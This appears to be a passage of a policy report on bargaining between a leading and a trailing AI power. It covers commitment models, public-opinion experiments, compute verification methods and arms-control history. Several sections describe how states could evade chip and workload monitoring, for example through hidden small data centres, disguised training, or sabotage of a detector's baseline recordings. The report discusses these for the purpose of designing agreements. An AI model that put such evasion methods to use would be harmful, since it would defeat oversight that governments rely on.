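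The same problem weakens evidence from the leader's present behaviour. The United States now acts under pressure from allies, trading partners and other powers, so its conduct may be poor evidence of what it would do without that pressure. Patell and Guest think a dominant state would still lose something by breaking its promise, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been admired for its wealth and inventions. They doubt this would be enough to restrain an aggressive government.

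### When the two kinds of leader would act differently

The trailing state would prefer to know which kind of leader it faces, but in the basic game it can't learn this from any signal. If a promise were enough to prevent an attack, an aggressive leader would make it too, because even keeping the promise would be better for that leader than war, and it could also choose to break the promise.

Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive leader also fears leaving its advantage unused. The leader might count the danger that its rival later builds powerful AI as a loss of r. The two kinds of leader then act differently if r is at least c and the penalty is at least V_D + c.

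Suppose r is 30 and the penalty is 90. An aggressive leader that makes the promise loses 30 whether it keeps or breaks it, since breaking it gains 60 but forfeits 90. If it refuses to promise and its rival attacks, it loses only 20, so it refuses. A restrained leader makes the promise, so the trailing state can tell the two types of leader apart.

The drawback of finding out this way is that the trailing state has to fight every aggressive leader it identifies. It also requires an unusual leader that would rather have a war now than hold an overwhelming advantage without using it. The trailing state learns less from a promise that both kinds of leader make and keep, but such a promise prevents the war.

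### When intentions change

The leader's intentions may also change after it makes the promise. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Nobody in government has ever held a decisive advantage, so even a long record of restraint is weak evidence of how they would use one.

Some historical cases support this worry. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes how Otto von Bismarck built a reputation for restraint after defeating Austria and France, which helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades. His successors undid this work. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme only after the United States had assured him, at his repeated request, that it would not try to overthrow him, but in 2011 it intervened militarily against him.

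In their last appendix, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained leader has a chance p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the trailing state waits, it expects to lose p × V_B, where V_B is its loss from being dominated. If it attacks, it loses c from the war. It therefore stays peaceful only if p is at most c/V_B. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 20%.

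This result also assumes, though Patell and Guest do not say so, that the change in the leader's intentions raises its gain from dominance above the penalty of 70. That penalty already restrains an aggressive leader who would gain 60, so a restrained leader that became this aggressive would still keep its promise. A new government that valued dominance at 90 would not. The 20% limit therefore applies to the chance of a change that raises the gain above 70. A bigger penalty also helps against changing intentions, because fewer future governments would value dominance above the penalty.

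The limit also applies only if the trailing state is sure that the leader starts out restrained. If the trailing state thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader already values dominance at more than the penalty, it can tolerate only about an 11% chance that a restrained leader will change.

Small risks add up over a long period. Suppose each new government has a 5% chance of wanting dominance enough to bear the penalty. The chance that at least one of the next four will do so is 18.5%, which the trailing state can accept. Over five governments it is almost 23%, and the trailing state would do better to attack.

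### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that the leader will get a decisive advantage. If the trailing state thought there was only a 40% chance of that, it could tolerate a 50% chance that the leader would then turn aggressive, because the chance of both happening would be 20%.

Uncertainty can also restrain the leader, but the trailing state can rely on this only while the uncertainty lasts. Suppose the leader has a 40% chance of gaining 60 from an attempt at domination and otherwise loses 20. The attempt is worth 12 on average, so a penalty slightly larger than 12 would deter a leader that had to decide while still uncertain. But the leader can wait until it has its most advanced AI. If it then learns from tests that the attempt would succeed, the expected gain rises to 60 and the small penalty no longer deters it.

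Power also shifts all at once in the game. If it shifted gradually, the leader could increase its deposit in steps. Suppose the gain from dominance grew by 15 a year for four years, and the leader added 15 to the deposit before each increase. The trailing state would notice a missed payment while it still had some strength to respond. Good behaviour in the early years would be much weaker evidence than these payments, since an aggressive leader has good reason to wait until it is strong.

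A gradual decline also makes war more damaging to the trailing state as it weakens. If its loss from war rises from 20 to 60, the state will tolerate up to a 60% chance of domination before it attacks. Peace then lasts because war has become a worse option for the trailing state, even though the leader's promise is no more reliable.

The game allows only war or peace, but the two states can also bargain. If the trailing state received a concession worth 10 that it would keep whatever happened later, the risk it could tolerate would rise from 20% to 30%. If domination would take the concession away, the limit would be about 27%. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that there is usually a range of outcomes both sides prefer to war. In their model, assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. A leader that can offer enough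 therefore does not need its rival to put much trust in promises about the distant future. But as the four-period example showed, when power shifts suddenly, even offering the whole of the first prize may not be enough.

Finally, only the leader makes a promise in the game. Patell and Guest leave for future research how restraint would work if both states bound themselves. Judging by their variable r, mutual restraint could help a good deal. If an aggressive leader expects to lose r by leaving its advantage unused, the minimum penalty that restrains it rises from V_D to V_D + r. When r is 30, the aggressive leader prefers an immediate war to keeping any promise. If the trailing state could credibly promise not to exploit a later lead of its own, and so reduce r to 10, a penalty of 70 would be enough for both kinds of leader to make and keep a promise of restraint.

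Such a promise would matter even if the leader had no wish to dominate anyone. To keep their game simple, Patell and Guest assume that only an aggressive leader fears being overtaken, though they presume that a restrained leader would fear it too. A restrained leader with enough of that fear might break its word in self-defence. A promise by the trailing state would face the power-shift problem in reverse, because that state would have to keep it after catching up. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, which would help with both states' promises.

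### Do people believe promises from a stronger state?

Outside AI, strong states' threats succeed only about a third of the time, according to the publisher's summary of *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025). Pauly argues that they fail because the weaker state expects to be punished even if it complies. A state that leads in AI faces a similar problem when it warns its rival not to attack, because the rival will comply only if it expects to be safe afterwards.

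Cebul and colleagues tested this idea in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more.

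Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge the American military presence even if the United States gave in. Chinese superiority reduced the credibility of China's promise by 0.18 points, and a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. The record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. It did not make China's threat less believable, and it helped about as much whether China was stronger or weaker.

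This is encouraging for a leader that wants to reassure its rival, because a good record outweighed the distrust its power caused. But the effects were small, and knowing China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in how far people believed its promise. The stronger state in the experiment also had an edge in only one region, far short of a decisive advantage over every rival. Chinese superiority made the threat more credible by about 0.4 points, so respondents became more willing to give in even though they trusted the promise less, as the weakened state did in the game.

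The experiment also has a weakness that Takei identified. In the scenario where China broke its word by pressing Vietnam for more, it also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, kept the behaviour the same. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Takei told some of them that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace, and didn't mention a commitment to the others.

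Learning of the broken commitment lowered respondents' average belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The share who thought they would be likely to believe such promises fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If other publics react in the same way, a leader that broke its promise to a rival might keep much of the trust of its allies, the countries whose trust it has most to lose.

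The damage was also narrow. Takei used four other measures for each country, including willingness to work with its government and trust in its citizens, and only three of the eight results showed a significant loss. Respondents still wanted to cooperate with the offending country on shared concerns. Takei shows that a state loses credibility after breaking a promise, but not whether the prospect of that loss makes anyone believe the promise beforehand.

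Evidence is mixed on whether citizens punish their own leader for breaking a promise. Takei cites two experiments in which Americans disapproved of a president who broke a commitment to stay out of a conflict or keep the peace, but also a failed attempt to replicate one of them. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, argues that respondents in such experiments may simply dislike inconsistent politicians, whatever the subject.

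Such punishment can reassure a rival only if the rival expects it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans how the people of a hostile country would judge a leader who threatened an American base and then backed down. Respondents expected the leader's approval to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if the leader had made no threat. The drop was about as large for a dictatorship as for a democracy, which suggests that China's leaders could also bind themselves with public promises. But the experiment tested an empty threat, and citizens may be more forgiving when a leader breaks a promise to a rival.

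Quek compared all four kinds of cost in one set of experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. In the scenario, Country X threatened war over a piece of territory, and its signal had no cost, a low cost or a high cost. Respondents rated how likely Country X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
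| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Reducible costs were the only kind that persuaded people even when they were low, which fits the case for escrow. High sunk costs also persuaded people. It is reasonable to believe a threat on that basis, but in Patell and Guest's game an aggressive leader would willingly accept sunk costs to make a false promise of restraint. If people judge promises as they judge threats, high sunk costs could reassure a trailing state that should stay worried.

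All the respondents in these four studies were members of the American public, whereas policymakers in a trailing state would be making a decision that could determine whether their country survives. Cebul and colleagues expect policymakers to think further ahead than the public and so to care more about whether a promise will hold. That would make a record of restraint more valuable to the leader, but the trailing state would also be quicker to notice a penalty that the leader will soon be able to withstand.

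## Cheating, stalling and excessive demands under an agreement

A penalty restrains a state only if someone notices the breach. In Patell and Guest's game, the leader cannot dominate its rival without everyone knowing, but a state could secretly break a real AI agreement for months. It could also exploit its partner without breaking any rule, by dragging out the talks or raising its demands. A state that does this may still want a deal. Governments negotiate over arms to disarm, to make the balance more stable or to gain an advantage, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have historically pursued several of these aims at once.

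### Four forms of exploitation

Both states have an incentive to develop AI in secret. A limit on AI holds the trailing state in second place, so hidden work may be its only way to catch up. The leader has more chips and better methods, so it would gain more from each month of cheating than the trailing state would. And a state that expects its rival to cheat has a defensive reason to do the same.

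A state that expects to be stronger later is tempted to stall. This is usually the leader while its advantage is growing, but a trailing state that is building its own chip factories may also want to wait. An interim freeze on development protects the trailing state from delay by the leader, but it can also tempt the trailing state to prolong the talks to keep the leader frozen. The states could loosen the freeze slightly each month, so that delay gradually weakens the trailing state's position without giving the leader a sudden advantage.

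The trailing state might also use shared technology to overtake the leader. The leader takes less risk by sharing a model with a rival that has few chips, or chips with a rival that lacks the methods to use them well. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify transfers of AI knowledge and chips about as well as they have verified earlier transfers of similarly sensitive technology, such as civilian nuclear energy. But they expect misuse by the recipient to remain the main obstacle, even with better tools.

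Patell and Guest warn that a leader that has found a way to bind itself may face excessive demands. Suppose, in the four-period example, that the leader has put 2 in escrow to back an even split of the last three prizes, which gives it 1.5. If its rival could get the deposit confiscated on a false charge, the leader would be free to take 2.8 but would have lost 2, leaving it with 0.8. It would therefore give up as much as 0.7 to avoid the charge. A deposit of 1.4 would still hold the leader to the even split, and its rival could extort only 0.1. In either case the rival would be partly bluffing, because its own share would fall from 1.5 to 0.2 if the agreement collapsed. Still, an enormous penalty is riskier for an honest leader here than in Patell and Guest's game.

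Fear of each form affects what a state offers, what it wants to happen first, and how long it wants the deal to last.

| Feared behaviour | Opening offer | Order of steps | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret development | Limits loose enough that a small breach would change little | Inspections begin before either state gives up chips | Short terms, with renewal only if inspections go well |
| Stalling | A quick interim deal, even on worse terms | A freeze comes before talks on the final terms | A deadline for the talks |
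| Overtaking with shared technology | Money or remote use of a model, but no copy of it | Small transfers, with a check after each | Access that the leader can end |
| Excessive demands | Less than the leader could credibly promise | A complete list of obligations comes before the deposit | A fixed end date |

Some of these precautions conflict. A trailing state that fears stalling has reason to sign quickly, but if it also fears secret development, it has reason to wait for reliable inspections. If the inspections take several years to develop, the state may lose most of its bargaining power before they are ready.

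### Why inspections are hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle much like Fearon's. Arms races are expensive, so two states should prefer to agree on whatever outcome the race would have produced and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove it is complying by letting in enough inspectors.

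In the model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was arming, the two could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a breach would leave both states where they would have been without a deal, and until then both would save the cost of the arms race.

Inspections reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to catch cheating often enough to deter it without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or rearm than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

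Suppose a state would gain 30 from a secret programme that succeeded and lose benefits worth 10 if the other side found out. To deter it, monitoring has to catch more than 75% of attempts. Suppose spying alone would catch 40%, and the monitoring state would then value the deal at 20 more than an attack. If every further ten percentage points of detection made an attack worth 5 more, that state would prefer the deal until detection reached 80%, so the two could settle on a level between 75% and 80%. If every ten points made an attack worth 6 more, it would prefer the deal only up to about 73%, and no level of inspection would prevent both cheating and an attack. One remedy is to give the monitored state more to lose. If it would also lose trade benefits worth 10 if caught, a detection rate just above 60% would be enough to deter it.

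Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why inspections in Iraq failed. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

For AI, how severe the trade-off is depends on what the inspectors need to know. Counting chips is relatively safe. Large data centres are easy to spot, and in the United States most belong to private companies. A chip count reveals little about the models running there, although a visit could show a saboteur where the power and cooling systems are.

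Checking what the chips are doing is much more sensitive. Developers train and run models on the same machines, so an inspector may have to examine code, data or a model's weights to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. An inspector could also steal the weights by copying them, which is not possible with a missile. The leader has more to lose from such a theft. The trailing state may worry more about revealing how far behind it is, much as Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they might expose its military weaknesses.

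Identical rules would also expose the two countries to different degrees. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a state that controls its press and hides much of its economic and military affairs, because inspectors would have more to discover. By that reasoning, China would reveal more economic and military secrets than the United States, even though American companies have the more valuable models. Both countries could reduce the risk by keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend.

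Computers may be able to ease the trade-off in a way that human inspectors, who remember what they see, cannot. A program can check a rule and disclose only the result. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that rival governments could examine such a program line by line before either trusted it with any secrets.

### How verification would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared models and their outputs came from the computations it described, and that those models meet the agreed rules. They must also confirm that known data centres are not doing anything else, and that there are no hidden ones. A state that cheats will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so even perfect monitoring of declared chips is of little use if the state can easily hide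 others.

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chip records its work and proves what it ran | A state may distrust chips that its rival designed or made |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | Both states have to trust the devices and the analysis |
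| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work and rerun parts of it | A cheater can disguise one kind of work as another |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

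If three independent layers of verification each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, together they would catch 87.5% of breaches. But the layers may not be independent, because a government that could frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

Finding the chips is a separate problem from checking their use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. New chips are easier to follow. Inspectors could track them from the factory, as Scher and colleagues propose, and governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

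Existing chips are harder to find because they can be kept at small sites that look much like ordinary buildings, which Scher and colleagues thought might escape detection. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to hide them.

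That would be enough to make a strict cap meaningless. At the speed Scher and colleagues assumed, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run at their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 could complete a run about 85 times that size in 100 days. A looser cap would be easier to verify, because a cheater would need a larger and more visible site to exceed it, but it would also allow more dangerous models.

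To check declared data centres without exposing their secrets, Harack and colleagues propose using cryptographic commitments, short codes that work like fingerprints for data. As a data centre operates, trusted equipment produces fingerprints of the centre's code, inputs and results. The operator gives the inspecting state these fingerprints but keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints, and the operator brings the matching data to a neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that nobody has altered the data, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result. The inspecting state can keep its tests secret too, so that the operator can't design a forbidden model to pass them.

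A hardware-enabled guarantee could do more of this checking through devices beside the chip. Harack and colleagues doubt that new features inside AI chips would be quick to introduce or easy to trust. Nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and new chips would take several years to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. Devices outside the chip could use older technology that both states can inspect more easily, and engineers might be able to build and install them with several months of focused work.

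Baker and colleagues think the personnel-based methods are closest to ready. They expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until there has been much more research and testing. Harack and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

### What the 2026 prototypes have shown

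Researchers have since tested some of the parts. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the chip's permitted work, which was running a model or sitting idle, and taught a detector to flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. In a day of tests, the detector caught all 188 complete episodes in which the chip alternated between permitted work and secret training, typically within three seconds. Two other 2026 studies, which Kimpson reviews, trained detectors on known examples of forbidden work. Those detectors recognised ordinary training at least 97% of the time, but one caught only 43% of a disguised form of training it had not seen before.

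Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine signals from many chips. An operator could also sabotage the original recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to one part of them made the detector completely miss one kind of hidden training, and no alarm revealed the problem. The experiment used a very small model and did not test an operator who kept adjusting a disguise until it worked.

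*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Each state would be able to check the other's components, so neither would have to trust a processor made by its rival. Inspectors who checked 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affected only one record in a thousand. Nobody has built the gateway, though its designers think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The gateway would stop a cheater from sending the results of secret work over the network, but guards would still have to stop people carrying them out of the building.

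The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps to record work on a rack of H200s and then recomputes it, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing has set up H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team will publish its failures as well as its successes. Harack describes a test in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran a jointly inspected program on private data without revealing the data to one another. The test relied on confidential computing, a security feature that some Nvidia chips already have. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

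Location checks may be available sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Manufacturers could add this check through a firmware update. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. These checks would help inspectors find diverted chips but would not show what the chips were computing.

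*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists physical inspection and power monitoring among the methods governments could use now. It describes built-in compute meters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches as still in research. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

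### Whether the chips should enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that rely only on verification with agreements in which the chips block forbidden work. Under a verification agreement, a state can leave at any time by ignoring the rules, and its rival can do the same as soon as it finds out. Under an enforced agreement, states can give the chips new rules only if all, or a large share, of the participating states approve, so a state that wanted to leave would have to defeat the controls or gradually make new chips without them.

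Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth *U*, and losing is worth nothing. If the race resumes, there is a probability *p* that it ends in a catastrophe, which is also worth nothing. Otherwise the state that cheated first wins with probability *w*. The agreement is stable if

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1.

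Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state will cheat only if doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. A higher chance of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. So does faster detection, because it gives the cheater less time to build a lead.

Aarne and Petrie argue that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than an enforcement agreement, because the victim of cheating could respond at once and keep the cheater's chance of winning close to one half. Under enforcement, the victim could be unable to respond. A state might secretly find a flaw that unlocked its own chips, and then veto any update that would unlock its rival's. If that raised its chance of winning to 85%, cheating would be worth about 1.15, more than keeping the agreement.

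The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a government would presumably rather lose to other people than to an AI that destroyed everyone. If losing were worth 0.3, cheating would be justified at a 68% chance of winning instead of 74%. The model also assumes that any detected breach ends the agreement, although states might tolerate a small one.

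### When easy exit is dangerous

The basic model also assumes that the two states start as equals, which matters most when one of them leads. Suppose the leader has five times as many chips and would have an 80% chance of winning even if both states resumed the race on the same day. At the earlier values, leaving would be worth 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 for an equal deal, so even instant detection would not keep it in the agreement. It would stay only if it put the danger of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the terms were worth at least 8% more to it than an equal deal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. Those concessions would have to stay attractive for as long as the leader could leave.

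Easy exit makes an agreement safer when both states can respond quickly and with similar strength, but fragile when one would resume the restricted work far ahead of the other. It also leaves both with large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could suddenly use for everything the agreement had forbidden. Aarne and Petrie note that the danger of the race that could follow might discourage cheating. But it would also make a mistaken accusation much more harmful.

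Enforcement would be the better choice if even a short breach could be decisive. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not think a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours. Even if AI progress were ten times faster than today, a day of undetected work would bring only ten days of progress at today's pace. But the advantage would grow each day the breach went undetected, so the argument for easy exit depends on fast detection.

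It also depends on the victim being willing to act. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would expect to gain more from cheating than if the United States responded as soon as it detected a violation. The United States could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how it would respond to particular violations.

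Like the mutual veto over computing power, an enforced agreement can let any state hold the others' chips hostage if the rules on each chip expire every three months and every state has to approve new ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules, but if the only parties are the United States and China, either could still block an extension. The chips could instead fall back on a basic set of permissions that nobody could revoke, which would keep hospitals and businesses running while the governments argued. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

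### Small steps, matched exits and early warning

The states could limit what either can gain by cheating at any one time by dividing a large exchange into small steps. Suppose a state could gain 30 by breaking its side of a single large exchange and would lose only 10 in future benefits, so it would cheat. If the states divided the exchange into ten equal steps, it could gain only about 3 by cheating on one of them, and losing 10 would deter it. The benefits would have to continue after the last step, or the state would have nothing to lose by cheating then.

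Harack and colleagues recommend introducing verification gradually, which would also let each state learn how much its inspectors were revealing. But small steps take time, and the state that gains from delay will want them as small as possible. The size of a step is also hard to judge in AI, since a seemingly minor exchange of methods might make a much better model possible.

Matched withdrawal rights would release both states from the limits if either one left, so neither would be bound alone. In an enforced agreement, both states' chips could unlock at the same time. The trailing state would still be weaker. If the leader had 500,000 chips and the trailing state 100,000, a full release would restore the five-to-one advantage immediately. The states could instead release 50,000 chips each per month. They would be level for the first two months, and the leader would need ten months to recover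 its whole stock. Someone other than the leader would have to control the chips or their licences to prevent the leader from releasing them all at once, and the leader would probably demand something in return for accepting the delay.

Early warning gives the victim more time, but only if the victim does not treat every alarm as a breach. Suppose a breach occurs in 2% of months, and the monitoring system raises an alarm in 95% of months with a breach and 5% of months without one. Only about 28% of alarms would then be real. A state that left the agreement at the first alarm would usually be reacting to a false alarm, so it would do better to demand an urgent inspection and prepare to leave if the inspection confirmed a breach.

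The accused state could help restore trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive checks, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. If some of its chips had gone missing, the other states could also refuse to license those chips to operate, so that anyone who found or stole them could not use them. A cheater could stall the investigation too, which is a reason to set a deadline for access. Baker and colleagues point out that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a state may also refuse because inspectors would see secrets unrelated to the agreement, as Iraq did when it had no forbidden weapons left to hide.

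## What past and current negotiations show

Governments have bargained over a lead in weapons several times in the past century. Negotiators faced a different form of the fear of exploitation in each of these cases: the American offer to give up the atomic bomb, the naval limits of 1922, the treaty against missile defences and the nuclear deal with Iran. The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026, and the older cases help in judging how far those talks have progressed.

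### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the new UN Atomic Energy Commission with a plan for giving them up. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

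The Soviet Union, as the trailing state, would therefore have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

The Americans feared that they would disarm in return for a promise while the Soviet Union built bombs in secret, protected by its veto. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would map their military industry, and that an authority dominated by America's friends would run their nuclear programme. The United States could also stop halfway, after the Soviet programme had come under foreign control but before it had given up any American bombs. Even if it gave them all up, its scientists would still know how to make more.

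Smaller, matched steps might have helped. The United States could have handed over three bombs when the Soviet Union declared its mines, three when inspectors entered its plants, and the last three when the authority took charge. But the United States could have built replacements, and it would have kept its know-how even after sharing it.

Both sides continued their nuclear programs during the negotiations. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and the Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

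The Baruch Plan may have failed because of distrust over the order of steps, which is the usual explanation, or because Stalin might have refused any arrangement that stopped him from building his own bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. The record fits both explanations, so it cannot show that a better order of steps would have worked.

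American officials also disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought it could last up to 20 years, while many scientists expected four or five. Anyone who believed Groves had little reason to make the offer more generous. The United States could not dominate the Soviet Union even with a monopoly, which supports doubts that an AI lead would be decisive. But this is weak evidence, because the United States could not have won a war with its nine bombs.

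### The Washington Naval Treaty and the intercepted cables

Britain had the largest navy in 1921, but the United States was building faster and could afford to overtake it. Japan was well behind both. When the Washington conference opened in November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) if Britain and Japan also made cuts. Many of the 30 were still under construction, and Congress was reluctant to pay for them, so the United States might never have gained the lead that Hughes offered to give up.

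The treaty of February 1922 fixed the total tonnage of each country's capital ships.

| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had asked for a fleet 70% the size of the American one. Its naval planners believed that a fleet of that size could defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, but that one of 60% could not. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The United States feared that Japan could threaten the Philippines if it had 70%.

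Hughes knew how far Japan would go because American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November Tokyo told the delegates to fall back to 65% and, if necessary, to 60%, in return for limits on bases in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 60% and got it. In Fearon's example of two players dividing $100, a player who knows that the other will settle for $31 can insist on $69. The codebreaking may have made agreement more likely, because Hughes knew what Japan would accept, but it also gave the United States most of the gains from a deal.

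In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam. Japan also kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet was much less of a threat to the Japanese home islands. A trailing state can therefore accept an unequal ratio if other terms make the leader's extra strength harder to use.

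The treaty had no inspectors and little need for them, because a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. But it didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building cruisers until another treaty capped them in 1930. A cap on one measure of AI could similarly redirect competition to other measures, as Kaplan warned about perplexity.

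Yardley described the codebreaking in a 1931 book that sold very well in Japan. Japanese officers who had opposed the ratio from the start now had evidence that the Americans had cheated their country. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed two years later. The book was probably a minor cause, since Japan had already invaded Manchuria and its navy wanted parity. Still, an advantage gained by spying can hurt the winner later if the loser finds out, and a leader in AI may be unusually good at this kind of spying. A trailing state that suspects its cables are not secure may give its delegates no fallback position, which would make the talks slower and more likely to fail.

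### The ABM Treaty and the balance that disappeared

The United States and the Soviet Union were much closer to equals when they limited missile defences in 1972. The United States had better radars and computers, while the Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow and had more land-based missile launchers (1,618 to 1,054). Each feared that the other would strike first and have defences good enough to stop the few missiles that survived.

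The United States and the Soviet Union took years to agree on limits to missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that it made no sense to limit weapons that only protected people. The Soviet position changed as the United States moved towards building its own defence, a programme that barely survived in the Senate in 1969. The two countries then signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two sites, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one. A companion agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers, so neither state had to limit its defences while the other added launchers.

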